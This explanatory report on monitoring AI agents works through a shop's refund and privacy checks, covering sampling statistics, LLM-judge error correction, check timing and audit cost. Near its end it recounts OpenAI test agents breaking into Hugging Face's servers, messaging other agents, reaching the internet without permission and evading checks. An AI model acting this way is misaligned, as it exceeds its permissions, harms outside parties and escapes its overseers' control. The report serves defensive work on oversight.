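The nearest evidence comes from the R-Judge benchmark, where the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to cases that depend on what a text means, including privacy leaks and bad advice. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct, but its rules came from the benchmark's own catalogue of risks. The records it missed also depended on meaning. R-Judge mixes privacy with other harms, so neither result gives a miss rate for privacy leaks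 alone.

A language model can read for meaning, but it also makes errors. Li and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the complete traces of their 152 runs. It missed 24 of the 72 violations and wrongly flagged five of the 80 acceptable runs. The judge in ContrAgent's test made the opposite error, stopping most legitimate work. A shop that uses such a monitor for its e-mails therefore has to measure both kinds of error on its own messages, because results from another task may not even show which kind will be more common.

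Language models also make errors when they write the rules. A skill's documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model that drafted VIGIL's rule left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged a change to a single appointment. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the meaning of a text in only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language. Even a correct set of rules can be incomplete. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe customer-service runs, their rules caught about 75%, and they attributed the rest to violations that no rule covered. The shop's manager can check the refund rule in a minute, but a privacy policy needs many rules, and a missing one is much harder to notice.

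The software can also make mistakes when it translates calls into events. An early version of the software that Kekatos and colleagues used recognised approvals partly by the letters "ack", which also occur in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack, so it counted some ordinary actions as approvals. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The shop can rule out such a mistake by testing its few payment tools one by one.

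Finally, harm can build up over steps that each look acceptable. This may explain much of AgentSpec's low score in the VIGIL test, since Li and colleagues describe it as deciding on one pending action at a time. Kekatos and colleagues note that AgentSpec supports some rules about history, so a different set of rules might have scored higher. A running total solves the problem for refunds, but personal data has no comparable sum. The agent might give a repair firm a customer's first name in one message, the street in another and mention a wheelchair in a third. Together, the messages could identify a disabled person, but a rule against this would have to list every revealing combination. The firm may also be able to identify the customer by combining the messages with information of its own, which no trace of the agent's activity would contain.

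Suppose the agent leaks personal data in 100 sessions, and the shop's privacy rules perform only as well as the five general rules did on R-Judge. By the formula, a check of every message would then find about 24 of the leaks and miss about 76. The shop couldn't identify the missed leaks from the monitor's log, because it records them the same way as harmless messages. If employees instead read a random 10% of sessions and recognised nine in ten of the leaks they read, they would find about nine.

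## What can a sample show?

Employees who read a random sample of sessions will eventually find a privacy breach that the automatic check missed. How long this takes depends on how rare breaches are and how many sessions the employees read. Suppose the agent leaks personal data in one session out of 10,000, or about five sessions a day, and the shop's employees read a random 1% of each day's sessions, or 500. Assume for now that they recognise every breach they read.

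If a share p of all sessions contains a breach, a randomly chosen session is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It follows that:

chance of at least one breach in the sample = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. With p = 0.0001 and n = 500, the chance is 4.9%, so the readers find nothing on about 19 days out of 20. They find their first breach after 20 days on average, and by then about 100 have occurred.

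| Sampling rate | Sessions read per day | Chance of meeting a breach on a given day | Average wait for the first one | Breaches by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5% | 20 days | 100 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 39% | 2 days | 10 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 92% | 10 hours | 2 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 99% | 5 hours | 1 |

The waits are averages, and an unlucky shop waits much longer. At a sampling rate of 1%, the readers have a 5% chance of finding none of the roughly 300 breaches that occur in 60 days.

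The table also assumes that breaches are spread evenly over the month. If a faulty update causes 150 breaches in one day and the agent leaks nothing for the rest of the month, the monthly total is the same, but the readers have a 78% chance of finding at least one breach that day. They would miss the episode if they took the month's whole sample of 15,000 sessions from another day, so the shop should spread its sample over every day.

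### What a clean sample rules out

Most daily samples contain no breach, which doesn't mean that the agent has stopped leaking. To find out how high the rate could still be, we can set the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n sessions contain no violation, the true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce a sample with no violations less than one time in 20.

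One clean day of 500 sessions therefore rules out only rates above 0.6%, or 300 breaches a day. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the shop needs 30,000 clean sessions, which takes 60 days. Even an agent that leaks in only one session out of 100,000 has a 26% chance of at least one breach in those 30,000 sessions. After one breach, the shop needs about 47,000 sessions in total, or 95 days, to support the same claim.

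The shop can't solve this by restarting the count after each breach, since any agent will produce a clean run given enough attempts. A new count makes sense only if the shop has repaired the fault, and then the earlier clean sessions are evidence about a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

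They also describe how much a failure-free period reveals about the future. Someone who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure, and who knows nothing else about it, should expect it to run for a further time t without failure with this probability:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the probability is one half. If we count sessions instead of hours, 30,000 clean sessions give an even chance that the next 30,000 will be clean too. The shop's readers need 60 days to read 30,000 sessions, which the agent handles in about 14 hours.

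### Estimating a success rate

The same 500 sessions are much more useful for judging correct resolution, because failures are common enough to appear in every sample. If the agent resolves 95% of sessions correctly, the sample will contain about 25 failures. The usual 95% margin of error for a share s is:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.95 and n = 500, the margin is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 93.1% and 96.9%. The margin would be almost the same if the agent handled five million sessions a day, because it depends almost entirely on the number of sessions in the sample. Reading four times as many sessions halves the margin.

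Whether 1.9 points is precise enough depends on how small a change the shop wants to detect. If the success rate falls to 90%, one day's sample will nearly always show the agent is below its target. A fall to 94% adds 500 wrong resolutions a day, but one day's sample can't reliably distinguish it from chance. A week of samples, with 3,500 sessions, has a margin of about 0.8 points and would show that fall in about seven weeks out of ten.

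### When the judge makes mistakes

These margins assume that whoever judges a session judges it correctly. Suppose the shop uses a language model to judge all 50,000 sessions, and the model flags 8% of them as wrongly resolved. Employees have checked some of its verdicts. They found that it catches 80% of real failures, which is its sensitivity, and passes 97% of correctly resolved sessions, which is its specificity. In the terms used so far, it has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Its flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

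flagged share = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, faced the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. Solving the equation for the failure rate gives their correction:

failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

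For the shop, the corrected failure rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77, or about 6.5%. Out of 1,000 sessions, 65 are real failures, and the model catches 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the 935 sessions that are fine, for a total of 80. Without the correction, the shop could also wrongly conclude that an agent misses its target. If exactly 5% of sessions failed, the model would flag almost 7%.

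Any error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity carries over into the corrected figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for the margin that includes this uncertainty. If the employees checked 500 random sessions, they would find about 32 failures and 468 correct resolutions, and the margin around 6.5% would be about 2.2 percentage points. Their verdicts on those 500 sessions alone would give the same margin, so having the model judge the other 49,500 would not make the estimate more precise. The shop saves work only if it reuses the same sensitivity and specificity on later days.

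A different method, PPI++, makes better use of the model's verdicts. It starts from the failure rate people found in their sample. If the model flags a larger share of sessions in that sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains too many failures, and the method lowers the estimate by part of the difference. In this example, the margin would fall to about 1.5 points. However, PPI++ generally needs new human verdicts for each version of the agent.

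*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why reusing a judge's old error rates is risky. One language model judged biology answers from two others. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's, where 1 is no better than guessing. A comparison that corrected both models' scores with one set of error rates favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. If the shop installs a new model in its refund agent, employees should therefore check the judge again before comparing the new agent with the old one.

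Fiedler also advises more caution about any estimate from a weak judge. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable when that number is small. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on R-Judge, and the rules flagged unsafe records only slightly more often than safe ones. The divisor in that case is 0.073, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the corrected rate by almost 14 points.

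Even a good judge can't measure how common privacy breaches are this way. With five breaches among 50,000 sessions and the error rates above, it would flag four breaches and about 1,500 harmless sessions. A tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate would affect the result more than the breaches do, and the formula could return a negative number.

### Counting calls and choosing sessions

A sample of 500 sessions contains 4,000 tool calls. If the shop wanted to know what share of calls used the right order number, it might put n = 4,000 into the margin formula and get 0.7 points instead of 1.9. This would be too optimistic, because calls in the same session resemble each other. An agent that opens the wrong order at the start will probably make the other seven calls with the wrong number too. If ρ is the correlation between calls in a session and m is the number of calls per session, the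 sample is worth this many independent calls:

number of calls / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the 4,000 calls give as much information as about 890 independent calls, and the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. If every session were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the 4,000 calls would give as much information as 500 independent calls.

The shop can also calculate the margin without knowing ρ. A program draws 500 sessions at random from the sample, allowing repeats and keeping each session's calls together, and calculates the share of correct calls. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results give the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines reviews of scientific papers, uses this method on much more clustered data. A language model classified 65,704 pairs as similar or not, but the pairs came from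 only 82 papers, so the researchers redrew whole papers 10,000 times and redrew the model's error rates each time.

Stratified sampling divides sessions into groups, or strata, and samples randomly from each at its own rate. Suppose the agent writes to an outside firm in 2,500 sessions a day, and four of the five daily breaches happen in those sessions. If the readers take 400 of their 500 sessions from this group and 100 from the rest, their chance of coming across a breach on a given day rises from 5% to 47%, with no extra reading. Sessions that have already passed a cheaper check could form another stratum.

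To estimate the overall rate, the shop has to weight each group by its share of the traffic. If the readers find two breaches among the 400 risky sessions and none among the other 100, the raw rate is 2 in 500, or 200 breaches a day. But risky sessions are only 5% of the traffic, so the weighted rate is 0.05 × 0.5% = 0.025%, or about 12 breaches a day. The readers also learn very little about ordinary sessions. By the rule of three, after 100 clean sessions the breach rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be more than 1,400 breaches a day among sessions the shop considered safe.

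Sampling rates can also differ unintentionally. By default, AWS X-Ray, Amazon's tool for tracing requests, records the first request of each second and 5% of any others, according to Mertz and Nunes (2023) in *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate*. This captures nearly all traffic at night and a smaller share at busy times. If the refund agent fails mostly when the payment service is overloaded, such a sample would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

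Mertz and Nunes propose selecting requests at random and discarding any whose type is already overrepresented in the sample. On five benchmark applications, their samples had 9% to 54% less error than those from the main alternative, which samples less as traffic grows. Their method slowed the applications by 1% to 6% more than the alternative did. It keeps rare types of request in the sample, but only in proportion to their share of traffic, so a shop looking for breaches would still want to read additional risky sessions.

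### Reading the results every morning

A 95% margin applies to a single look at the data, but the shop will check its resolution rate every day. If the true rate is exactly at the 95% target, each daily interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below the target and causing a false alarm. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 53%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each day, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however long the series continues. A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the days, giving day t a share of 5% / (t(t + 1)). Day 1 gets 2.5%, day 2 gets 0.83% and day 3 gets 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

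Each day's interval uses all the sessions read so far. On day 30, with 15,000 sessions, the margin is 0.72 points, compared with 0.35 for someone who looks only once. The wider margin lets the shop stop reading or act on the result on any day. The method assumes that the true rate stays constant, so a new version of the agent needs a new sequence. If the agent deteriorates without a new version, the months of earlier sessions will keep the estimate near the old rate for some time.

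### Why the shop samples whole sessions

The shop could read 40,000 tool calls a day by picking 10% of sessions and reading all eight calls in each, or by picking 10% of individual calls. Single calls are of little use for checking a rule about order, because a reader who sees a $900 refund but not the calls before it can't tell whether the agent obtained an approval first. When the shop picks calls independently, the chance of seeing both the approval and the payment in a given session is 1%, and the chance of seeing all eight calls is one in 100 million. Single calls are enough only for rules that a reader can check from one call, such as a ban on refunds above $10,000.

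A monitor can miss events even when nobody chose to sample single steps. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) discusses programs that must respond so quickly that their monitor has to switch off from time to time. It fills the gaps with a hidden Markov model, which represents the program as moving between states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has a probability of producing each event and of leading to each other state, and a learning algorithm estimates these probabilities from complete traces. The model is then used to calculate how likely each course of events is during a gap, and so how likely the program is to have broken the rule.

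For example, if 90% of comparable complete traces contained an approval at that point, the monitor might give the $900 refund a 90% chance of being compliant. Bartocci and Grosu compare three ways of doing the calculation:

- An exact calculation during the run often took more than ten times as much computing as monitoring the events themselves.
- A table of results prepared in advance is fast, but greater accuracy requires more memory, and the developers need to know beforehand how long the gaps may be.
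- A particle filter follows many simulated courses of events and counts how many end in each state. Adding more simulations improves the accuracy and takes more computing.

They also describe low-overhead checks of part of the program's state when a gap ends. For the shop, the check could look up the order in the approval system, which would settle the question without any model. When no such record exists, the probabilities can help estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, but they don't prove that it did so in a particular session. They also depend on the agent behaving as it did in the complete traces. If an update makes it skip approvals, the model will keep filling the gaps with approvals that never happened.

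### Failures too rare to measure

Some failures would be so harmful that one in 10,000 sessions is far too many. The shop would need 30 million clean sessions to show that its agent sends out the entire customer database in fewer than one session in 10 million. Reading that many would take 600 days if the shop read every session, or 164 years if it read 500 a day.

Engineers met this difficulty long ago in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. To observe a single failure, engineers would have to test one copy for more than a million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from six test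 programs and found that removing the last fault necessary to meet the requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A refund agent might partly qualify, since a shop can run many simulated sessions at once. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. They argue that the doubt is then about whether the tests are realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. For an agent, simulated customers would have to behave like real ones, and a judge with a 20% miss rate would pass one in five of the failures the test was meant to reveal. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the evidence engineers can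 collect differs between systems.

Researchers have since tried to predict rare failures of language models from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, don't just record whether a model misbehaves in response to a query. They estimate the probability p that it will, which may be small but is seldom zero. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. If Q is the score that one query in n exceeds, the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

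log(1/n) = aQ + b

Once they have fitted a and b, they can extend the line to a much larger n to predict how dangerous the worst query will be. In their main test, the queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes in that test, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

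This is impressive for predicting events the sample didn't contain, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety requirement. A forecast of one in 10,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

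In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make rare answers easier to measure. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would usually contain no failures.

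Their results also show that an estimate for one input can reveal little about others. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million. Rewording the question with nearly the same meaning raised it to 19%. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a shop that rents its model from a provider normally doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and answers, and they note that longer exchanges would also require a simulated user. The shop would protect its customer database better by removing the agent's access to bulk exports than by relying on an estimate of how rarely the agent would misuse that access.

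## How soon must a check finish?

Coverage and sample size determine how many violations the shop finds, and timing determines whether it can still do anything about them. Suppose the payment service lets the shop recall a refund for 30 minutes. After that, the money is in the customer's account and the shop can only ask for it back. An alarm that leads to a recall after 25 minutes saves the shop $900, but one that leads to a recall after 35 minutes doesn't. A check that examines every payment is fast enough if:

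interval + delay + response time < time until the harm is irreversible

Under the rule, the total time is the interval between checks, plus the delay before a verdict, plus the response time, which is how long it takes to stop or reverse the action. All three count because a refund made just after a check has started must wait a full interval for the next check, and then for the verdict and the response. The deadline in the shop's specification is the largest total allowed, so the deadline must be shorter than 30 minutes.

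If a check runs every 10 minutes, the verdict and the recall must together take less than 20 minutes. The table compares four arrangements, with all times in minutes.

| Check on refunds | Interval | Delay | Response time | Total | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, every 10 minutes | 10 | 5 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| Program, every hour | 60 | 5 | 10 | 75 | No |
| Every 10 minutes, and an employee confirms each alarm | 10 | 25 | 10 | 45 | No |
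| At every payment, and an employee confirms each alarm | 0 | 25 | 10 | 35 | No |

In the last arrangement, the shop already checks as often as it can, but the recall still comes five minutes too late. The shop could let the program recall payments by itself and have the employee review each recall afterwards, since the shop can reissue a refund that was recalled by mistake. Otherwise, it has to hold the payment until the employee decides.

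The hourly check is too slow to guarantee a recall, but it still saves some of the money. If unapproved refunds happen at random times, the share that the shop recalls in time is:

(time until irreversible − delay − response time) / interval

This gives (30 − 5 − 10) / 60, or 25%. Any interval up to 15 minutes would give 100%. If the hourly check examined only a random 10% of payments, the shop would recall 2.5% of unapproved refunds, even if the monitor caught every one it examined.

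An e-mail with a customer's medical details reaches the parcel firm within seconds, and the shop cannot recall it. The harm is irreversible almost immediately, so no interval between checks is short enough and the check has to block. A blocking check must also be quick, because somebody may be waiting for the message. Simple rule checks like ContrAgent's take well under a millisecond, but a language model that reads a message for meaning might take four seconds. If 95% of the agent's replies go out within 17 seconds, adding four seconds to each would raise that time to 21 seconds and break the shop's reply-time requirement. The shop could use the slow check only on messages to outside firms, where no customer is waiting.

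It could also hold those messages in a queue for 10 minutes, long enough for a check that runs every three minutes. But if the queue sends each message after 10 minutes even when the check hasn't finished, an overloaded monitor will let leaks through. The specification therefore has to define what happens when a check doesn't finish. For refunds and personal data, it is safer to keep holding the action.

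For a rate requirement, the harm builds up over many sessions. Suppose the shop has enough staff to correct 5,000 wrong resolutions beyond the number it allows. If a faulty update lowers the success rate from 95% to 90%, the agent produces 2,500 extra failures a day and reaches that limit in two days. Daily sampling is fast enough, because waiting up to 24 hours for a sample, reading it for eight hours and restoring the old version in one takes at most 33 hours. If the rate falls to 94% instead, the agent produces 500 extra failures a day, so the shop has 10 days and can collect a week of samples before deciding. A week of samples would still miss the fall about three times in ten, and collecting a second week would take longer than the 10 days available.

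### Time limits in cars and industrial plants

Car makers apply the same inequality to electronic faults. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. The blog post *FTTI* (2024) gives an example interval of 500 milliseconds for a car that accelerates without the driver's command.

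Engineers divide this interval between detection and reaction. For example, a monitor might compare the pedal position with the engine's power every 50 milliseconds and react only after three bad readings in a row, because a single one may be electrical noise. In the worst case, the third bad reading comes 150 milliseconds after the fault. If the car then needs 200 milliseconds to cut the power, the total is 350 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 150. A safety manual for a Texas Instruments microcontroller likewise requires checks frequent enough for the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval.

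Both parts of this method involve judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to partition the interval but gives them very little guidance on how. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The shop has less trouble with refunds, because the payment service sets the cut-off. If card payments and bank transfers have different recall periods, the shop should use the shorter one, just as the car maker uses the minimum time. It is less clear whether a leak does harm when the e-mail leaves the shop, when someone reads it or when someone misuses it. The shop can observe only the first, so it makes sense to count from there.

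The protection itself can also fail. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, classifies safety functions by how often they have to act. An emergency valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high is in low-demand mode if it has to close no more than once a year. It could be stuck for months before anyone noticed, so engineers test it at set times. They measure its reliability by the average probability that it will fail when needed. In continuous mode, the safety function keeps the plant safe during normal operation, as a controller does when it constantly limits the speed of a machine. If it fails, danger can follow almost at once, and engineers measure its reliability by dangerous failures per hour. High-demand mode falls between the two. It covers systems that have to act more than once a year and also uses the hourly measure.

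For the valve, suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and that each test finds and repairs any fault. At time t after a test, the probability that the valve is stuck is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over a test interval of length T is:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year, T is 8,760 hours and the average probability of failure is 0.0088. With a test every three months, T is 2,190 hours and the probability falls to 0.0022. Testing four times as often therefore makes the valve a quarter as likely to fail when needed.

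This holds only if the tests find every fault. Suppose a tenth of faults are of a kind the test cannot reveal, and the valve stays in service for 10 years. Those faults add an average of 0.0088 however often engineers run the test. The quarterly schedule then gives about 0.011 instead of 0.0022, which is worse than yearly tests that find everything.

The refund agent's monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. The shop can test the refund limit by sending the monitor a fake, unapproved $900 refund and checking that it is blocked. If the agent attempts five unapproved refunds a day, as in the earlier example, the monitor is in high-demand mode. With one test a day, a fault lasts 12 hours on average before the next test, and two or three refunds get through. If the payment service rejects unchecked requests, a broken monitor stops refunds instead of releasing them. A block on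 exporting the whole customer database is closer to low-demand mode. It may not be needed for years, and without tests the shop would learn that it was broken only when the agent tried to export the data.

### Inspections of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to verify that no state is diverting material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* bases the timing of inspections on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state already has the necessary factories, has tested the processes and has built the other parts of the weapon. The glossary says the time between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time, and it sets three goals for detection.

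| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, not yet used in a reactor | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The first row doesn't satisfy the timing rule. A state could convert diverted metal in 10 days, while an inspector might discover the loss only after a month. Conversion time excludes transport and weapon assembly, so the real margin is somewhat better than the table suggests, but the goals include no stated time for governments to respond. The goals seem to be a compromise between what the physics would require and how often the agency can send inspectors. The agency also accepted longer detection times in states where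 it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same conversion times, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. The agency now sets the frequency of inspections in an individual plan for each state. Larrimore, who helped draft the older Safeguards Criteria, explains in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that this uniform set of inspection requirements remains in use for some states. One month, three months and one year are therefore best treated as the classic values, which no longer apply everywhere.

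The three goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a weapon in a short time. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms. A state could also remove a little at a time, and each removal might be smaller than the measurement error. Inspectors look for this by comparing how much material should be in the plant with how much is there, over a longer period.

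The shop needs a similar pair of checks. A 10-minute check suits a single $900 refund, but it won't reveal that the agent has refunded $40 each for hundreds of kettles that nobody returned, because each refund looks normal. To find these refunds, the shop can compare the month's refunds with the goods returned to the warehouse. By then it is too late to recall the payments, but the shop can still find the fault and prevent further losses.

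### States that last less than the interval

Some checks examine the state of a system at set times instead of reading a record of events. A state that begins and ends between two checks leaves nothing for the monitor to find. Suppose the agent makes a customer's file public so that a repair firm can read it, and makes it private again four minutes later. A program that lists all public files every 10 minutes has only a 40% chance of finding it. In general, for a state that begins at a random time and lasts less than the interval:

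chance of seeing it = duration of the state / interval

To be sure of seeing every such state, the shop needs to check at intervals no longer than the shortest state that matters. Assuming random timing is also optimistic. A scheduled job could open files one minute after each ten-minute check and close them four minutes later, so the checks would never find them open, though checks at varying times would find some of them.

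The time a check takes sets a lower limit on the interval. Bartocci (2013), in *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems*, calculates this limit for a group of small computers that monitor a shared rule. In each round, the computers read their sensors, exchange the changes, evaluate the rule and do their ordinary work. With n computers, and leaving out an optional vote on the result, the shortest safe period is the sum of the longest time each step can take:

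period = reading + n × message + evaluation + ordinary work

Bartocci tested the design on a heating control with four microcontrollers. The messages in one round, this time including those for the vote, took up to 0.585 seconds, and evaluating the rule took up to 0.032 seconds, so a round must last at least 0.62 seconds. Part of the rule was that two safety buttons must never both be down. If someone held both down for 0.2 seconds, the monitor would have at most about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. A faster processor would hardly improve this, because sending messages takes up most of the round.

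If the file service records in an event log every time a file becomes public or private, a program that reads the log every 10 minutes will find all of these changes, including the ones that lasted a minute. The interval then affects only how late the shop learns of them. Ten minutes may still be too late for a public file, because an outsider can copy it at once. The shop should therefore check the tool call before the file becomes public.

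Event-driven checks have their own timing problem because, as Bartocci points out, their workload is unpredictable. Suppose the monitor can process 10 calls a second, about twice the refund agent's average, and on the Monday after a sale the agent makes 15 a second for 10 minutes. By the end, 3,000 calls are waiting, and the last of them will not be checked for another five minutes. An after-the-fact check on refunds could still meet its deadline, with five minutes less to spare. If the same monitor had to approve each call before it took effect, customers would wait up to five minutes. The shop should therefore calculate the delay from its busiest hour, not the daily average.

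### What a real delay can reveal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the attack ended on July 13. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19 and linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the first commands and seven days after the attack ended.

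The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the start. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to July 9, which would make the delay 11 days. In OpenAI's account, July 9 is when an agent took control of an application on another cloud platform and gained a base for later attacks. Car makers have the same difficulty deciding when a hazardous event begins.

Whichever of these dates is used, OpenAI found out far too late. By July 12, a day after the first commands, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Preventing that would have required the interval between checks, the delay and the response to total less than about a day, so even a daily review could not have guaranteed it.

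OpenAI had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It did not run them on the tests in which these agents took part, so a shorter interval between checks would have made no difference. The security alert of July 19 concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, where the agents had been active since July 13. These dates aren't enough to tell whether the alert came minutes or days after the activity that triggered it.

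Even the final identification depended partly on chance. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had made the attack public four days earlier.

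Another part of the delay came after people had seen a warning sign. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. About five weeks later, on July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Under the timing rule, those five weeks count as response time, so checking more often would not have shortened them.

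OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though this would have helped only if someone had acted on the alert. OpenAI was assessing its own system, after improving the monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The estimate may be right for a repeat of the same attack, but a new kind of attack could take longer to detect.

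OpenAI has therefore set a limit on the response as well. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This way, a slow investigation no longer gives the agent more time. An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes. Fortune reports that the agents took 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Spread evenly over five days, that is about 73 actions every 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

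## What does checking cost, and how much is worth buying?

Checking more often costs money, and so does using a larger sample or a more careful monitor. How the shop should calculate what to spend depends on how the harm arises. Some faults do harm every day until someone finds them, so a longer wait for the next check allows more harm. Others are over in a moment, and only a check that catches that particular action can prevent its harm.

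### Faults that last until someone finds them

Suppose an update leaves the agent with last year's returns policy, and it wrongly refunds 25 kettles a day. At $40 each, the fault costs $1,000 a day until someone notices. An employee looks for such faults by comparing a sample of recent sessions with the current policy. Each audit takes half a day and costs $200.

Let c be the cost of an audit, T the number of days between audits, λ the average number of new faults per day and h the harm a fault does per day. The shop spends c/T a day on audits. A fault that starts at a random time lasts T/2 days on average before the next audit, so:

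cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, is zero. This gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c / λh)

If a new fault appears once in 100 days, λ is 0.01 and T* is √40, or 6.3 days.

| Days between audits | Cost of audits per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $5 | $205 |
| 3 | $67 | $15 | $82 |
| 6.3 | $32 | $32 | $63 |
| 14 | $14 | $70 | $84 |
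| 30 | $7 | $150 | $157 |

The shop doesn't need precise estimates to use this formula. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%, and the shop would have to misjudge h by a factor of four to be that far off.

Because of the square root, if the fault cost $100,000 a day, a hundred times as much, the best interval would shrink only tenfold, to about 15 hours. Auditing a hundred times as often, every hour and a half, would cost about $3,200 a day in total, compared with $630 at the 15-hour interval.

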